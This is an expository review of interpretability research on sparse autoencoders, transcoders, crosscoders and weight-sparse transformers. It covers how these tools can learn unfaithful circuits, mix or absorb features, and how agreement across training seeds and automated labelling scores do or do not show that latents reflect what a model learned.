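The same feature often appears in several layers, and ordinary transcoders have to represent it again in each one. Anthropic's *cross-layer transcoder* (CLT) avoids this repetition by having each latent read the activation at one layer while allowing it to write to the output of that layer and every later one. This describes the model accurately when several layers add to the same feature. But when a later layer uses an earlier result to compute something new, a latent that writes both results at once leaves out that step.

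Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, built a network by hand to compute (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), where each input is 1 or −1 and XOR means that the two differ. The first layer has four units:

e = ReLU(a − b − 1), f = ReLU(b − a − 1), g = ReLU(c − d − 1), h = ReLU(d − c − 1)

If a is 1 and b is −1, for instance, e equals 1 and f equals 0. The second layer combines the four results:

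i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1)

This equals 1 only if both pairs differ.

The CLT reproduced both layers perfectly on all 16 possible inputs without using any second-layer latents. Its first-layer latents formed a lookup table. Four of them each activated on one of the four inputs that make the formula true, and wrote the intermediate results and the final answer at the same time. Four others activated on inputs in which a pair matched. A circuit drawn from this CLT shows i coming directly from a, b, c and d, whereas in the network i depends on e, f, g and h, and deleting the second-layer unit removes the answer. Ordinary transcoders, one for each layer, recovered both steps.

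The difference arises because, once a latent is active, writing to more layers adds little or nothing to the penalty, whereas activating another latent in a later layer adds more. Some penalties depend on the length of a latent's decoder vectors, but they use the combined length. A latent that writes a vector of length 1 to each of four layers has a combined length of √(1 + 1 + 1 + 1) = 2, while four separate latents that each write one of these vectors have a total length of 4. Lange and colleagues suggest adding up the lengths layer by layer, which would remove the single latent's advantage. A reader who tried this on a Qwen 3 model reported little change in how the active latents were spread across layers.

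A lookup table can be small when there are only 16 inputs, but Lange and colleagues accept that one might not be feasible in a language model. They therefore looked for signs of skipping in two real models. In GPT-2, the CLT's first layer often had more than three times as many active latents as its later layers, while ordinary transcoders with matching training had similar numbers in every layer. In Gemma 2 2B, nearly all of the CLT's contribution to the predicted word came from the first two layers, while the contribution of ordinary transcoders built up steadily across layers. The GPT-2 comparison is better controlled, because the Gemma CLT and transcoders came from different developers.

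The two tools also produced different explanations of why Gemma correctly predicts "sell" after "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or" in the MIT software licence. Ordinary transcoders showed general latents for lists of present-tense verbs combining with latents for forms of "sell". When the researchers steered against the verb latents, the prediction changed to "selling", and steering had a similar effect on a licence they had made up. The CLT had no counterpart to these latents, and its circuit looked like pure memorization. As in Olah's example, the sparser explanation involved memorizing. The steering result suggests that the verb latents matter to the model, but nobody knows the true circuit, so Lange and colleagues cannot rule out that the CLT is right.

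Some readers questioned whether a skipped step matters. One wanted to see inputs from outside the training data, such as values other than 1 and −1, on which the CLT and the network give different outputs. This reader thought an unfaithful circuit was a problem only if it led to wrong predictions about such inputs. Lange and colleagues welcomed the test, which they had not run, but replied that two procedures can give the same output on every input and still work differently, as sorting algorithms do. Another reader pointed out that a single layer could compute the whole formula, and asked why the circuit matters if the outputs are right. Lange and colleagues answered that a CLT is meant to show how the original model solved the task.

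The two sides disagree less than they seem to if an explanation is judged on its predictions about interventions as well as inputs. Setting e, f, g and h to zero inside the network changes i from 1 to 0, but the CLT's circuit implies that i would stay at 1. This prediction is wrong even if the CLT's predictions are correct for every input.

### Too few active latents

Olah's transcoder could have represented the true mechanism but found a sparser one. An SAE whose L0 is too low cannot use enough latents to represent the true features. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) generated artificial activations from 50 known features, of which 11 were active on average, and trained SAEs with L0s of 5, 11 and 18. The SAE with an L0 of 11 learned every feature correctly. The one with an L0 of 18 learned many of them but mixed others together, and in the one with an L0 of 5, every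 latent mixed features together.

More training would not have helped. The SAE with an L0 of 5 had a mean squared error of 2.73, lower than the 4.88 of an SAE with the 50 correct directions and the same limit. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso prove that below the true L0, the correct dictionary is not even a local minimum of the error, so training moves away from it. In a smaller example with a true L0 of 2, an SAE that started with the correct dictionary lost it when they limited its L0 to 1.8. Hillar and Sommer's uniqueness theorem does not apply here, because it assumes exact reconstruction.

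A made-up example shows why mixing features lowers the error. Suppose two features at right angles each have strength 1 when active, and the first is present in 80 per cent of the inputs that contain the second. The SAE can use only one latent on these inputs. If the latent points along the second feature alone, it misses the first in 80 per cent of cases, so the average squared error is 0.8. If its direction also includes 0.8 of the first feature, the squared error is 0.2² in 80 per cent of cases and 0.8² in the rest, which averages 0.16.

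Features that rarely occur together also mix, but with opposite signs. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest that a latent for French poetry might contain a negative component of a Harry Potter feature. Steering a model with such a latent changes several features at once, possibly in combinations that never occurred in training.

These results undermine the common practice of comparing SAE designs by plotting their reconstruction error against L0. At an L0 of 5, the correct dictionary would rank below the mixed one on such a plot.

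In a real model nobody knows the true L0, or whether there is one. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained SAEs on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B and tested how well a few latents could detect labelled concepts. Performance peaked at an L0 of around 200, and they note that many public SAEs have an L0 below 100. They also propose using the average absolute cosine similarity between pairs of latents as a warning sign that needs no labels. Latents that contain pieces of the same features are further from perpendicular, so this average should be lowest near the correct L0. It was in the artificial data, but in one Gemma layer it stayed almost flat over a wide range of L0, so it is better for ruling out a very low L0 than for choosing an exact one. At an L0 of 750, some Gemma latents seemed cleaner and others more mixed, so a single L0 may not suit every latent.

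### Concepts that drop out of the description

A sparse dictionary can hide a concept even when its reconstruction is perfect. In 2024, Chanin and colleagues described one way this happens, which they called *feature absorption*. Suppose a model has one direction for "animal" and another for "elephant", and both are active whenever a text mentions an elephant. A faithful SAE uses a separate latent for each direction. But if the elephant latent's direction includes the animal direction, that latent can reconstruct the same activation alone. The animal latent can then stay off, which lowers the L0 without making the reconstruction worse.

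The animal latent now responds to dogs, horses and whales but not to elephants. Someone who labelled it "animals" after looking at its strongest examples would probably not notice the gap, and a monitor that relied on it would miss every elephant. How common absorption is depends on the method. Shabalin and Piotrowski did not see it in their transcoders by default, although some changes to training could cause it.

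Sparsity can also distort a comparison between two models. Researchers use a *crosscoder*, a dictionary trained on both models at once, to find what fine-tuning changed, for instance between a base model, which only continues text, and the chat model made from it. Each latent has one activation level but two decoder vectors, one for each model. If a latent's decoder vector for the base model has zero length, the latent looks like a concept that chat training introduced.

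Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, found two reasons to doubt this reading. Both come from a widely used penalty, which charges each latent j, with activation fⱼ, the amount

fⱼ × (‖dⱼ,base‖ + ‖dⱼ,chat‖)

where the d's are its two decoder vectors. One problem is *complete shrinkage*, which affects concepts that both models have but that are weaker in the base model. In a simplified case, let the activation be 1, let s be the concept's strength in the base model, and let d be the length of the base vector. Training then minimizes

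(s − d)² + λd

If a concept has strength s in a model, the best length for its vector in that model is d = s − λ/2, or zero if s is no more than λ/2, where λ is the weight of the sparsity penalty. If λ is 0.4, a concept with strength 1 in the chat model and 0.2 in the base model gets a vector of length 0.8 for the chat model and 0 for the base model. The crosscoder then makes the concept look new in the chat model, although chat training only strengthened it.

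The other problem is *latent decoupling*, in which the crosscoder uses different latents for the same concept in each model. A shared latent has no advantage under the penalty, because one latent with two vectors of length 1 incurs the same penalty as two latents with one such vector each.

To detect both problems, Minder and colleagues took the chat vector of each supposedly new latent and found the multiple of it that best explained the base model's activations. They divided this by the best multiple for the chat model. A ratio near 0 means the concept is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means it is equally present in both models. On Gemma 2 2B and its chat version, the crosscoder had 3,176 latents that looked specific to the chat model, but most of them showed signs of shrinkage or decoupling.

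Changing the sparsity rule largely solved the problem. A BatchTopK crosscoder, which keeps a fixed total of the most active latents across a batch of inputs, showed almost no shrinkage or decoupling at the same L0 of 100. This rule has no penalty that shrinks the vectors, and a shared latent uses one place where two separate latents would use two. But limiting the number of active latents does not fix the other faults. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso used BatchTopK for most of their experiments, and Olah's penalty was already close to a count of active latents.

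### Building sparsity into the model

All of these errors arise because a second network imitates the first. If the model itself is sparse, researchers can describe its parts instead. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) trained small transformers on Python code and set all but the largest weights to zero after every training step. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. Each neuron then has only a few connections, which a researcher can follow directly.

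The researchers compared sparse and ordinary models of similar ability on 20 simple tasks, such as choosing a single or double quotation mark to end a string. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that still performed well with every other part of the model fixed at its average activation. The sparse models' circuits were about 16 times smaller. The one for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron responds to any opening mark, while another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and the second to copy its type. When the researchers deleted only a circuit's nodes, performance on the task fell sharply.

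The account of how one model closes brackets passed a harder test. The circuit estimates how deeply a list is nested by averaging a signal for open brackets over all the text so far. If that is right, a very long list should dilute the signal, and the full model did close long nested lists wrongly. Ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) extends the analysis to individual weights and finds explanations for a substantial fraction of the nonzero ones, far more than in ordinary models.

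This clarity requires sparse models, which need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability. Gao and colleagues think sparse models are unlikely ever to match the most capable ordinary ones. In *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Gao calls the extra computation "a terrible cost" of being sure that the connections are sparse. The three circuits that the team explained in detail also came from tasks it had chosen because they seemed simple.

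To explain an existing model, the team trained a sparse model alongside it, with "bridges" that translate activations between the two. When they switched the quotation type in the sparse model and carried the change over to the ordinary model, the ordinary model became much more likely to choose the other quotation mark. This is encouraging, but the sparse model is again an imitation of the model being explained, so researchers have to check it as they would any other imitation.

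Even when the model is sparse, the search for a circuit can go wrong. Drori (2026), in *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, repeated the search on models trained on simple stories. One circuit had to predict "when" after a woman's name and "is" after a man's. The task is nonsense, so the model has no reason to contain a mechanism for it, but a circuit of about 30 nodes got more than 95 per cent of cases right. The circuit for the real task, choosing "she" or "he", needed about 10 nodes.

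In another experiment, the model had to choose "him" or "her" to refer to the first of two people in a sentence. The examples used to search for circuits always paired a man with a woman, so a circuit could succeed by matching the pronoun to the first name or by choosing the one that didn't match the second. When both people had the same gender, the full model was right 81 per cent of the time. Many of the circuits were almost always wrong, which suggests that they used the second name even though the model did not.

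Drori blames the search rather than the sparse training. Drori also set deleted nodes to zero, whereas Gao and colleagues replaced them with averages. Using zeros usually gave smaller circuits, but they may also be less faithful. A reader suggested a stricter search that deletes random or deliberately unfavourable sets of nodes, so that a circuit cannot depend on one lucky combination of deletions.

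Because researchers know the units of a sparse model, they can also use it to test SAEs and transcoders. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a small language model on children's stories. Only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each MLP were active at a time, so every MLP output was exactly a sum of eight fixed vectors, as the theory behind SAEs assumes. They gave an SAE the right number of latents and L0, and its error was only about 4 per cent. But the average cosine similarity between a neuron's vector and the closest SAE latent was 0.465, compared with about 0.24 for random directions.

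Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's SAE had recovered every feature once its L0 was right. Their features were all at right angles, whereas 8,192 vectors in this model's 256 dimensions have to overlap, which may explain the difference. A transcoder did better than the SAE, with an average similarity of 0.709. Korznikov and colleagues think this is because the transcoder has to reproduce the MLP's response to its inputs as well as rebuild its output.

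Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, aimed for a more capable model and a narrower guarantee. Steerling-8B, from the company Guide Labs, has about eight billion parameters. Between its transformer layers and its output is a layer of concepts with names and descriptions. To train it, the team compiled a library of more than 33,000 concepts and used it to label over a trillion tokens of text. The model's score for each possible next token y is an exact sum:

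ℓ_y = Σ_c φ_c(y) + ρ(y)

Here φ_c(y) is the contribution of concept c, and ρ(y) is the part that no concept accounts for. If "cooking" contributes 2 to the score for "oven", removing that contribution lowers the score by exactly 2. The model also learns from text with some words hidden, so deleting a word to test an explanation doesn't give it an unfamiliar kind of input.

The concept layer made the models slightly less efficient to train, but the drop in efficiency did not grow with model size. Steerling-8B's average benchmark score was within about 10 per cent of those of similarly sized models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation.

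However, the exact sum covers only the last step. An ordinary transformer still determines how active each concept is, and Madsen and colleagues do not claim that people can understand that part. They also note that a concept's name may be incomplete, as when a "sports" concept carries hidden information about gender. The concept's contribution to the score would be exact, but someone who saw only the word "sports" would misunderstand why the model gave its answer.

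## Whether agreement across random seeds shows that features are real

Nobody has a list of a real model's true features to check an SAE against, but a researcher can retrain the SAE from another random seed and see which latents recur. It is hard to tell whether a recurring latent reflects something the model learned or only how the researcher trained the SAEs.

### Measuring a match

Most studies compare the decoder directions of two latents by their cosine similarity. The usual threshold of 0.7 is lenient, since it accepts directions up to about 46 degrees apart, but chance matches have much lower similarity in a space with hundreds of dimensions. *PhysSAE* (2026), which applies SAEs to networks that solve physics equations, measures the chance level by matching two random dictionaries of the same size.

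Researchers either pair all the latents one to one, as Paulo and Belrose do, or match each latent to its nearest neighbour in the other dictionary. The choice rarely matters. When Gerasimov and colleagues tried both, the two sets of matched latents overlapped by 98 per cent.

Two other details matter more, and the first is duplicate directions. In *Beyond SAEs*, Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026) trained dictionaries of 12,288 directions on CLIP, a model of images and text. One version had an average similarity of 0.85 between seeds, but 5,564 of its directions were near copies of others. A penalty on similar directions removed all but one of these near copies, and the average similarity fell to 0.78.

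The other is the average activation, which is often far from zero. Directions that all point partly towards it are similar to each other even if they represent different things. Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Ablating Archetypes*, grouped the activations of the language model Pythia 160M into clusters and compared the cluster centres. Subtracting the average activation reduced the average similarity between centres from 0.362 to 0.002.

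### How many latents come back

Paulo and Belrose trained SAEs with 131,000 latents on one MLP of Llama 3 8B, changing only the seed. About 30 per cent of the latents were shared across seeds. Smaller SAEs trained on Pythia 160M shared 42 per cent. When they trained nine SAEs on Pythia, about 35 per cent of an SAE's latents had no match in any of the other eight, and the trend suggested that some would stay unmatched however many seeds they added. The overlap was smaller for SAEs with more latents and increased with longer training.

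Many of the unmatched latents were readable. One responded to "the" and similar words in legal language, and its label scored 0.91 out of 1, although its partner in the other SAE had a similarity of only 0.27 to it. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE usefully divides up activations but does not give a complete list of the features a model uses.

Two SAEs can also do nearly the same job with mostly different latents. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs trained on small amounts of data with a reference trained on 500 million tokens. With 25 million tokens, an SAE on Gemma 2 2B preserved the model's predictions about as well as the reference did, but shared only 17 per cent of its latents. The shared fraction rose from 2 per cent at 5 million tokens to 29 per cent at 50 million. Scores on tests that remove latents and measure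 the effect on the model did not improve steadily over the same range.

The type of SAE also affects agreement across seeds, though studies disagree about how. Paulo and Belrose found more agreement between ReLU SAEs, which use a sparsity penalty, than between TopK SAEs with the same sparsity. Song and colleagues found the opposite in their own settings. Different numbers of dead latents, which are never active, may explain part of the conflict.

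Gerasimov and colleagues compared several types of sparse autoencoder on GPT-2. They call a latent stable if it recurs in at least 95 per cent of the other runs and unstable if it recurs in at most 5 per cent. The JumpReLU variant in the table below learns a separate activation threshold for each latent.

| SAE type | L0 | Variance explained | Stable latents | Unstable latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
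| ReLU | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |

The ReLU SAE is by far the most stable, so someone choosing an SAE by stability alone would pick it, even though it leaves the largest share of the activation unexplained.

### What the stable latents do

For their main experiment, Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 TopK SAEs on GPT-2. They then compared the damage from switching off some of an SAE's stable latents with the damage from switching off some of its unstable ones. Because unstable latents are active less than half as often, they switched off four times as many of them. Removing the stable latents still hurt the reconstruction far more. It also did much more harm to GPT-2's next-token predictions when the researchers fed the damaged reconstructions back into the model. Stable latents, as a group, therefore carry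 information that GPT-2's later layers use.

Stable and unstable latents also respond to different kinds of text. Automatic labels mention substrings for 39 per cent of unstable latents and 11 per cent of stable ones. They mention phrases for 4 per cent of unstable latents and 32 per cent of stable ones.

As a control, Gerasimov and colleagues trained the same kind of SAE on a GPT-2 with random weights, and the fraction of stable latents fell sharply. If the SAE's design alone produced the agreement, it should have persisted. This is the best evidence that stability reflects something a model has learned, because it shows how rarely latents are stable when the model has learned nothing.

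Unstable latents are not necessarily noise. Their share fell with more training but levelled off at about 8 per cent after 10 billion tokens. Their individual directions changed from run to run, but they also stayed within much the same region of activation space.

### One plane, two dictionaries

A two-dimensional example shows how this can happen. Suppose part of a model's activation can be any point on a flat map. One SAE learns the directions north, east, south and west, while another learns northeast, southeast, southwest and northwest. Latents can't have negative activations, so each SAE needs all four of its directions to cover the map.

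Take the point three steps east and one step north. The first SAE describes it as

3 × east + 1 × north

and the second as

2.83 × northeast + 1.41 × southeast

Both reconstructions are exact and use two latents. The same holds for almost every other point, so if the points are spread evenly in all directions, the two dictionaries have the same reconstruction error and L0. Yet every direction in one is 45 degrees from its nearest neighbours in the other, a cosine similarity of only 0.71.

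If most points lay exactly north, south, east or west of the centre, sparsity would favour the first SAE, because it could describe each of those points with one latent. Disagreement of this kind therefore shows where different sets of latents can describe the data equally sparsely. A claim about the whole map would hold for both SAEs, but a claim about "the east feature" would depend on the seed.

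The example also shows a weakness in the usual threshold. These rotated directions have a similarity of 0.71, which just passes, so a study would count them as shared. With three dimensions the match can be worse, since a direction midway between three perpendicular axes has a similarity of 0.58 with each.

Gerasimov and colleagues tested the idea on artificial data with 100 known features in 32 dimensions. They confined 20 of the features to a single plane and left the other 80 unrestricted. The unrestricted features were recovered in nearly every run, while those in the plane were recovered in only about a quarter of runs.

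In GPT-2 the shared region is much larger than a plane. The unstable latents effectively spread over about 60 per cent of the available dimensions, compared with 80 per cent for stable ones. Any two regions that large must overlap to some extent, so the overlap is weaker evidence than it would be for a plane. Gerasimov and colleagues present rotation as one cause of instability and do not claim it explains every unstable latent.

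### Agreement that comes from the method

A researcher could get perfect agreement by giving every run the same fixed dictionary, but would learn nothing about the model from that agreement. Principal component analysis, which finds the perpendicular directions along which activations vary most, is a similar case. It uses no random starting values, so it gives the same answer each time.

In *Archetypal SAE*, Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025) provide a test of whether stable methods find better features. They made collages from known objects, passed them through four image models and checked how well a single learned direction could detect each object. Principal components did worse than a TopK SAE on three of the four models. Convex NMF, an older method, was more stable than the TopK SAE on the image model DINOv2 (0.93 against 0.54) but detected objects less accurately (0.76 against 0.81).

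#### Archetypal SAEs

Fel and colleagues' own method makes each dictionary direction a weighted average of real activations. They group the activations into 32,000 clusters and use the cluster centres C to build the dictionary:

D = WC + Λ

Each row of W holds nonnegative weights that sum to one, and Λ allows small departures from the resulting weighted averages. This design raised stability on DINOv2 from 0.54 to 0.93 with almost no loss in reconstruction quality. Accuracy on the collages rose from about 0.82 to 0.95. The directions also aligned better with those the models use to tell classes apart.

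Brzozowski and Chung traced the stability to the starting point, since every run begins with the same cluster centres as its dictionary and the dictionaries therefore agree perfectly before training. They distinguish *stability*, which is agreement at the end of training, from *stabilization*, in which runs that start far apart move closer together. Only stabilization shows that the data caused the runs to converge.

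They trained ordinary SAEs from the same cluster centres for comparison. The table gives the average cosine distance (one minus the cosine similarity) between matched directions from two runs, so lower numbers mean more agreement.

| | DINOv2 | Pythia 160M |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SAE, random start | 0.433 | 0.200 |
| Archetypal SAE, shared start | 0.243 | 0.170 |
| Ordinary SAE, shared start | 0.068 | 0.112 |

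SAEs that started from the same dictionary agreed more without the archetypal constraint than with it. Archetypal SAEs that started from different random dictionaries converged, but more slowly than ordinary SAEs. After 50 million tokens, the distance between them was about 0.35, compared with 0.17 for ordinary SAEs. These experiments were small, covering one layer of a language model and pictures of rabbits.

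The criticism does not undermine Fel and colleagues' gains on the collages, but the cause of those gains is unclear. An ordinary SAE that started from the cluster centres might do as well, but nobody has tested this. Neither study removed latents to see whether the more stable ones had cleaner effects on the model.

Researchers can also compare SAEs without realising that they share the same initialisation. Paulo and Belrose learned that Google DeepMind had used the same seed for every SAE in Gemma Scope, its public collection. They suspect this is why another team found such good matches between SAEs from neighbouring layers.

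#### Weight regularization

Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, added a small penalty on the squared weights of a TopK SAE. On the language model Pythia 70M, the shared fraction of live latents rose from under 2 per cent to about 35 per cent. They also tested *steering*, which means adding a latent's direction to the model's activations as it generates text. They used a language model to judge whether the text moved towards the latent's labelled concept, and the success rate rose from 6.3 to 13.0 per cent.

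This is the clearest case in which more agreement came with better causal results, but the two samples weren't alike. The penalty left about 90 per cent of the latents dead, with 1,699 of 16,384 surviving. The researchers sampled 300 survivors, but excluded 115 from the test because they received no valid label, whereas all 300 latents from the ordinary SAE stayed in. If those 115 had all failed, the success rate for the SAE trained with the penalty would have been 8.0 per cent.

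Jedryszek and Crook suspect that most of the benefit comes from the smaller dictionary, which fits Paulo and Belrose's finding that small dictionaries agree more across seeds. A comparison with an ordinary SAE of about 1,700 latents would show whether the penalty adds anything, but Jedryszek and Crook did not train one.

#### A better search for each activation

Choi and colleagues increased agreement without starting the runs from the same point. An ordinary encoder computes all the latents' activation levels in one pass, and these levels often suit the current dictionary poorly. Their method, ConSDL, instead searches for the best sparse set of levels for each activation, then updates the dictionary.

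Across four image and language models, ConSDL's average similarity between seeds was 0.84, about 18 per cent higher than the average for six kinds of SAE. This agreement is stronger evidence that the features are real than agreement between archetypal SAEs, because ConSDL's runs could have learned different features. But its latents were only about as good as the others at detecting labelled concepts, and Choi and colleagues did not test the latents' effects on the models.

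### Whether matched latents have matching effects

A direction is only half of a latent. The encoder decides which inputs activate it and how strongly, so two latents can point the same way but respond to different parts of an image. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, therefore compared what matched latents do. Li removed a latent's contribution from one layer of an image model and recorded the change in the model's output, δ₁. Removing the matched latent from another seed's SAE gave a second change, δ₂. The error, with both sums taken over 500 test images, was

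ε = Σ‖δ₂ − δ₁‖² / Σ‖δ₁‖²

A pair passes if ε is at most 0.25. Li tested 2,560 pairs in each of three settings:

| Setting | Pairs that pass | Pairs with encoder and decoder similarity above 0.7 | Of those, share that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 12% | 512 | 59% |
| SigLIP, layer 11 | 41% | 1,338 | 79% |
| DINOv2, layer 11, smaller SAE | 70% | 2,016 | 89% |

No pair below the 0.7 threshold passed the causal test in any setting. When Li shuffled the matches among the trained latents, none of the 4,608 pairs passed. Agreement across seeds therefore predicts causal agreement, and a latent without a close match almost never has a counterpart with the same effect. But a close match doesn't guarantee the same effect, since 208 of the 512 close matches at DINOv2's layer 6 failed the test.

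Li also made copies of each SAE that kept every decoder direction but shuffled the encoders. The matched directions had a similarity of exactly 1, yet all 640 pairs failed. These dictionaries would have counted as identical under a score based on decoder directions alone.

Li's formula for the difference between two latents' contributions at the edited layer helps explain the failures:

error = 1 + r² − 2rcρ

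Here c is the similarity of the decoder directions, ρ is the similarity of the latents' activation levels across inputs, and r is the ratio of their overall strengths. Even with the best possible r, the error is 1 − (cρ)², so cρ must be at least 0.87 for the error to fall to 0.25. A pair with a decoder similarity of 0.7 would miss this standard even if both latents were active on the same inputs. Meeting a threshold of 0.7 can therefore show that two latents are related, but not that one can replace the other.

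Li also tried to reproduce each latent's effect with a weighted combination of latents from the other SAE. This worked for at most 11 of the hundreds of weak matches in any setting. The SAEs may still divide up a shared region differently, since the compass example would fail this test too. With points spread evenly in all directions, the best fixed combination of the diagonal latents misses about 43 per cent of the east latent's contribution, by squared size, because the latents switch on for different points. A fairer test would remove the whole shared region from both SAEs and compare the effects.

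### Agreement on the wrong features

Choi and colleagues tested seven methods in 16 settings on artificial data, where the true features are known. When a method's runs agreed more, its dictionary was usually closer to the true one. The correlation between agreement and closeness to the truth was 0.90 for directions and 0.99 for activation levels. They accept that agreement does not establish that a method has recovered the truth. Their data were exactly sparse sums of fixed directions, which real activations may not be.

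Runs can also fail in the same way. In *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, Alexis D. (2026) trained 200 SAEs on artificial data in which some features occurred only together with others. All of them reconstructed the data almost perfectly, but none recovered the true dictionary. The similarity between a learned direction and the nearest true feature was typically between 0.5 and 0.7.

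Changing the seed can't correct an error that the training loss rewards. The mixed features that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found when L0 was too low could therefore appear with every seed, and so could an "animal" latent that doesn't activate on elephants.

Agreement is therefore informative only if the runs could have disagreed. They need different starting dictionaries and no constraint that forces them to agree, and the agreement should largely disappear on a model with random weights. Gerasimov and colleagues' stable latents meet these conditions, so they are unlikely to be the result of a particular seed. To rule out errors built into the loss, researchers would also have to change the SAE's design or sparsity and check that the matched latents still have the same effect on the model.

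## Readable labels, automated scores and human judges

Gerasimov and colleagues found far fewer stable latents when they trained an SAE on a GPT-2 with random weights. But the latents of an SAE trained on a random network often remain readable, and can be almost as easy to label as those from a trained network, because the usual scores measure something narrower than whether a label describes what the model has learned.

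### How a language model labels a latent

An SAE can have tens of thousands of latents, too many for people to label by hand. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, gave a similar job to GPT-4, which labelled the individual neurons of GPT-2. Researchers now use much the same procedure for SAE latents:

1. Run the model on a large collection of text and record how active the latent is at each token.
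2. Collect the passages where it is most active.
3. Show them to a second language model, the *explainer*, and ask for a short label, such as "sea birds".
4. Give a language model the label and some new passages, and ask it to predict where the latent is active.
5. Compare the predictions with the recorded activations.

Bills and colleagues scored labels by *simulation*. The language model predicts each token's activation from the label, and the score depends on how well the predictions correlate with the real activations. Simulation takes a lot of computation, so *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) introduced two tests that need less. In *detection*, the language model sees whole passages and picks out those that activate the latent. In *fuzzing*, it sees passages with some tokens marked and judges whether the marked tokens activate the latent.

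Suppose a latent responds to "gull" in "A gull took my sandwich". The label "the seaside" might pass detection, because gulls often appear in passages about the seaside. Fuzzing is harder to pass, because the label gives no clear reason to prefer a copy with "gull" marked to one with "sandwich" marked.

OpenAI released GPT-4's labels for 307,200 neurons in GPT-2, but found that they were worse than labels written by people. Scores improved when a larger model wrote the labels, and when GPT-4 revised its labels after thinking of possible counterexamples. They also improved when the researchers kept the model writing the labels the same but trained the networks being labeled with different activation functions.

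### Why a high score can hide many errors

A label depends on the texts that supply the examples. In 2021, Bolukbasi and colleagues found that a neuron in BERT could seem to represent one clear concept in one dataset and a different concept in another. Testing a label on new passages from the same dataset would not reveal the difference.

Many tests also use equal numbers of passages that activate the latent and passages that don't, which makes a label look more precise than it is. Suppose predictions based on a label are right for 90 per cent of each kind, a score of 0.90, and the latent is active in one in 1,000 ordinary passages. Among 100,000 ordinary passages, these predictions would correctly flag 90 of the 100 that activate the latent, but they would also flag 9,990 that don't. More than 99 per cent of the flagged passages would be false positives.

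Scoring on random passages can also miss systematic errors. The "animals" latent that stays off for elephants would probably score very well, because few random passages mention elephants.

*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) applied a stricter standard to the GPT-4 labels. Its observational test checks whether a neuron is active on all and only the texts that refer to the labelled concept. Its intervention test checks the causal claim that the model uses the neuron to pass on information about the concept. Even the labels in which GPT-4 was most confident had high error rates, and the neurons had little or no causal effect of the kind their labels implied. The paper studied single neurons, which often respond to several unrelated things, so SAE latents might do better.

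### Readable latents in random networks

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied the randomization test for saliency maps to SAEs. They used Pythia language models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters, and trained TopK SAEs with an L0 of 32 on the activations of five versions:

- the ordinary trained model
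- a model with new random weights, drawn to match the mean and variance of each trained weight matrix
- the same, but with the trained *embeddings*, the vectors that represent tokens as they enter the model, and the trained output weights left in place
- the model at its original starting point, before any training
- a control, in which the trained model received fresh random noise in place of each token's embedding

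In the control, the same word has a different input vector each time it appears, so a label should have no consistent pattern to describe.

Heap and colleagues sampled 100 latents from each SAE and used Llama 3.1 70B to write the labels and take the fuzzing test. They report the chance that Llama ranks a correctly marked example above an incorrectly marked one, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect judge. On the largest Pythia model, the scores for the trained and randomized versions overlapped, while the control scored close to 0.5. The reconstruction errors of SAEs on randomized models were also closer to those of SAEs on trained models than to the control's.

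Randomized versions of the smallest models did score relatively badly. Earlier work also found that auto-interpretability scores could distinguish trained one-layer transformers from random ones. A researcher who checked the score on a small model could therefore come to trust it, then apply it to a larger model where it no longer distinguishes trained from randomized versions.

#### Why random weights leave something to label

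One possible reason is that text already has a sparse structure, since any passage contains only a few of the words and ideas that a model might encounter. Suppose the vectors entering a layer are sparse sums of fixed directions, x = Aa, as in the uniqueness argument for SAEs. If the layer multiplies x by a random matrix W, the result is

Wx = (WA)a

The directions have changed from A to WA, but the sparse list a is the same, so an SAE can still find latents that correspond to particular words. Real layers also contain steps that are not simple multiplications. In small experiments, Heap and colleagues found signs that random networks with such steps preserve sparse structure and may add to it. They did not determine which effect explains the results on Pythia.

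The labels may therefore be true. If a latent in a random network responds to "although", the label "the word 'although'" correctly describes what its activation contains. Heap and colleagues accept that SAEs might faithfully interpret the simple computation a random network performs. Their result therefore differs from the edge detector's marks, which had no connection to the bird network. But the scores do not support the further claim that a latent represents something the model learned. If latents from random networks pass a threshold about as often as latents from trained ones, passing it gives a likelihood ratio close to 1 for that claim.

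#### How many different tokens activate a latent

Heap and colleagues expected trained models to have more abstract latents, so they measured how widely each latent's activity spreads across different tokens. In the examples that activate a latent most, let pₜ be the share of its total activation that falls on token t. The token entropy is

H = −Σₜ pₜ log pₜ

This is zero for a latent that responds only to "although", and log 8 for one that responds equally to eight different tokens. It separated versions of the model that had similar fuzzing scores:

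| Version | Fuzzing score in the largest model | Token entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | Well above chance | Rises in later layers |
| Randomized | Similar to trained | Usually lower, without the same rise |
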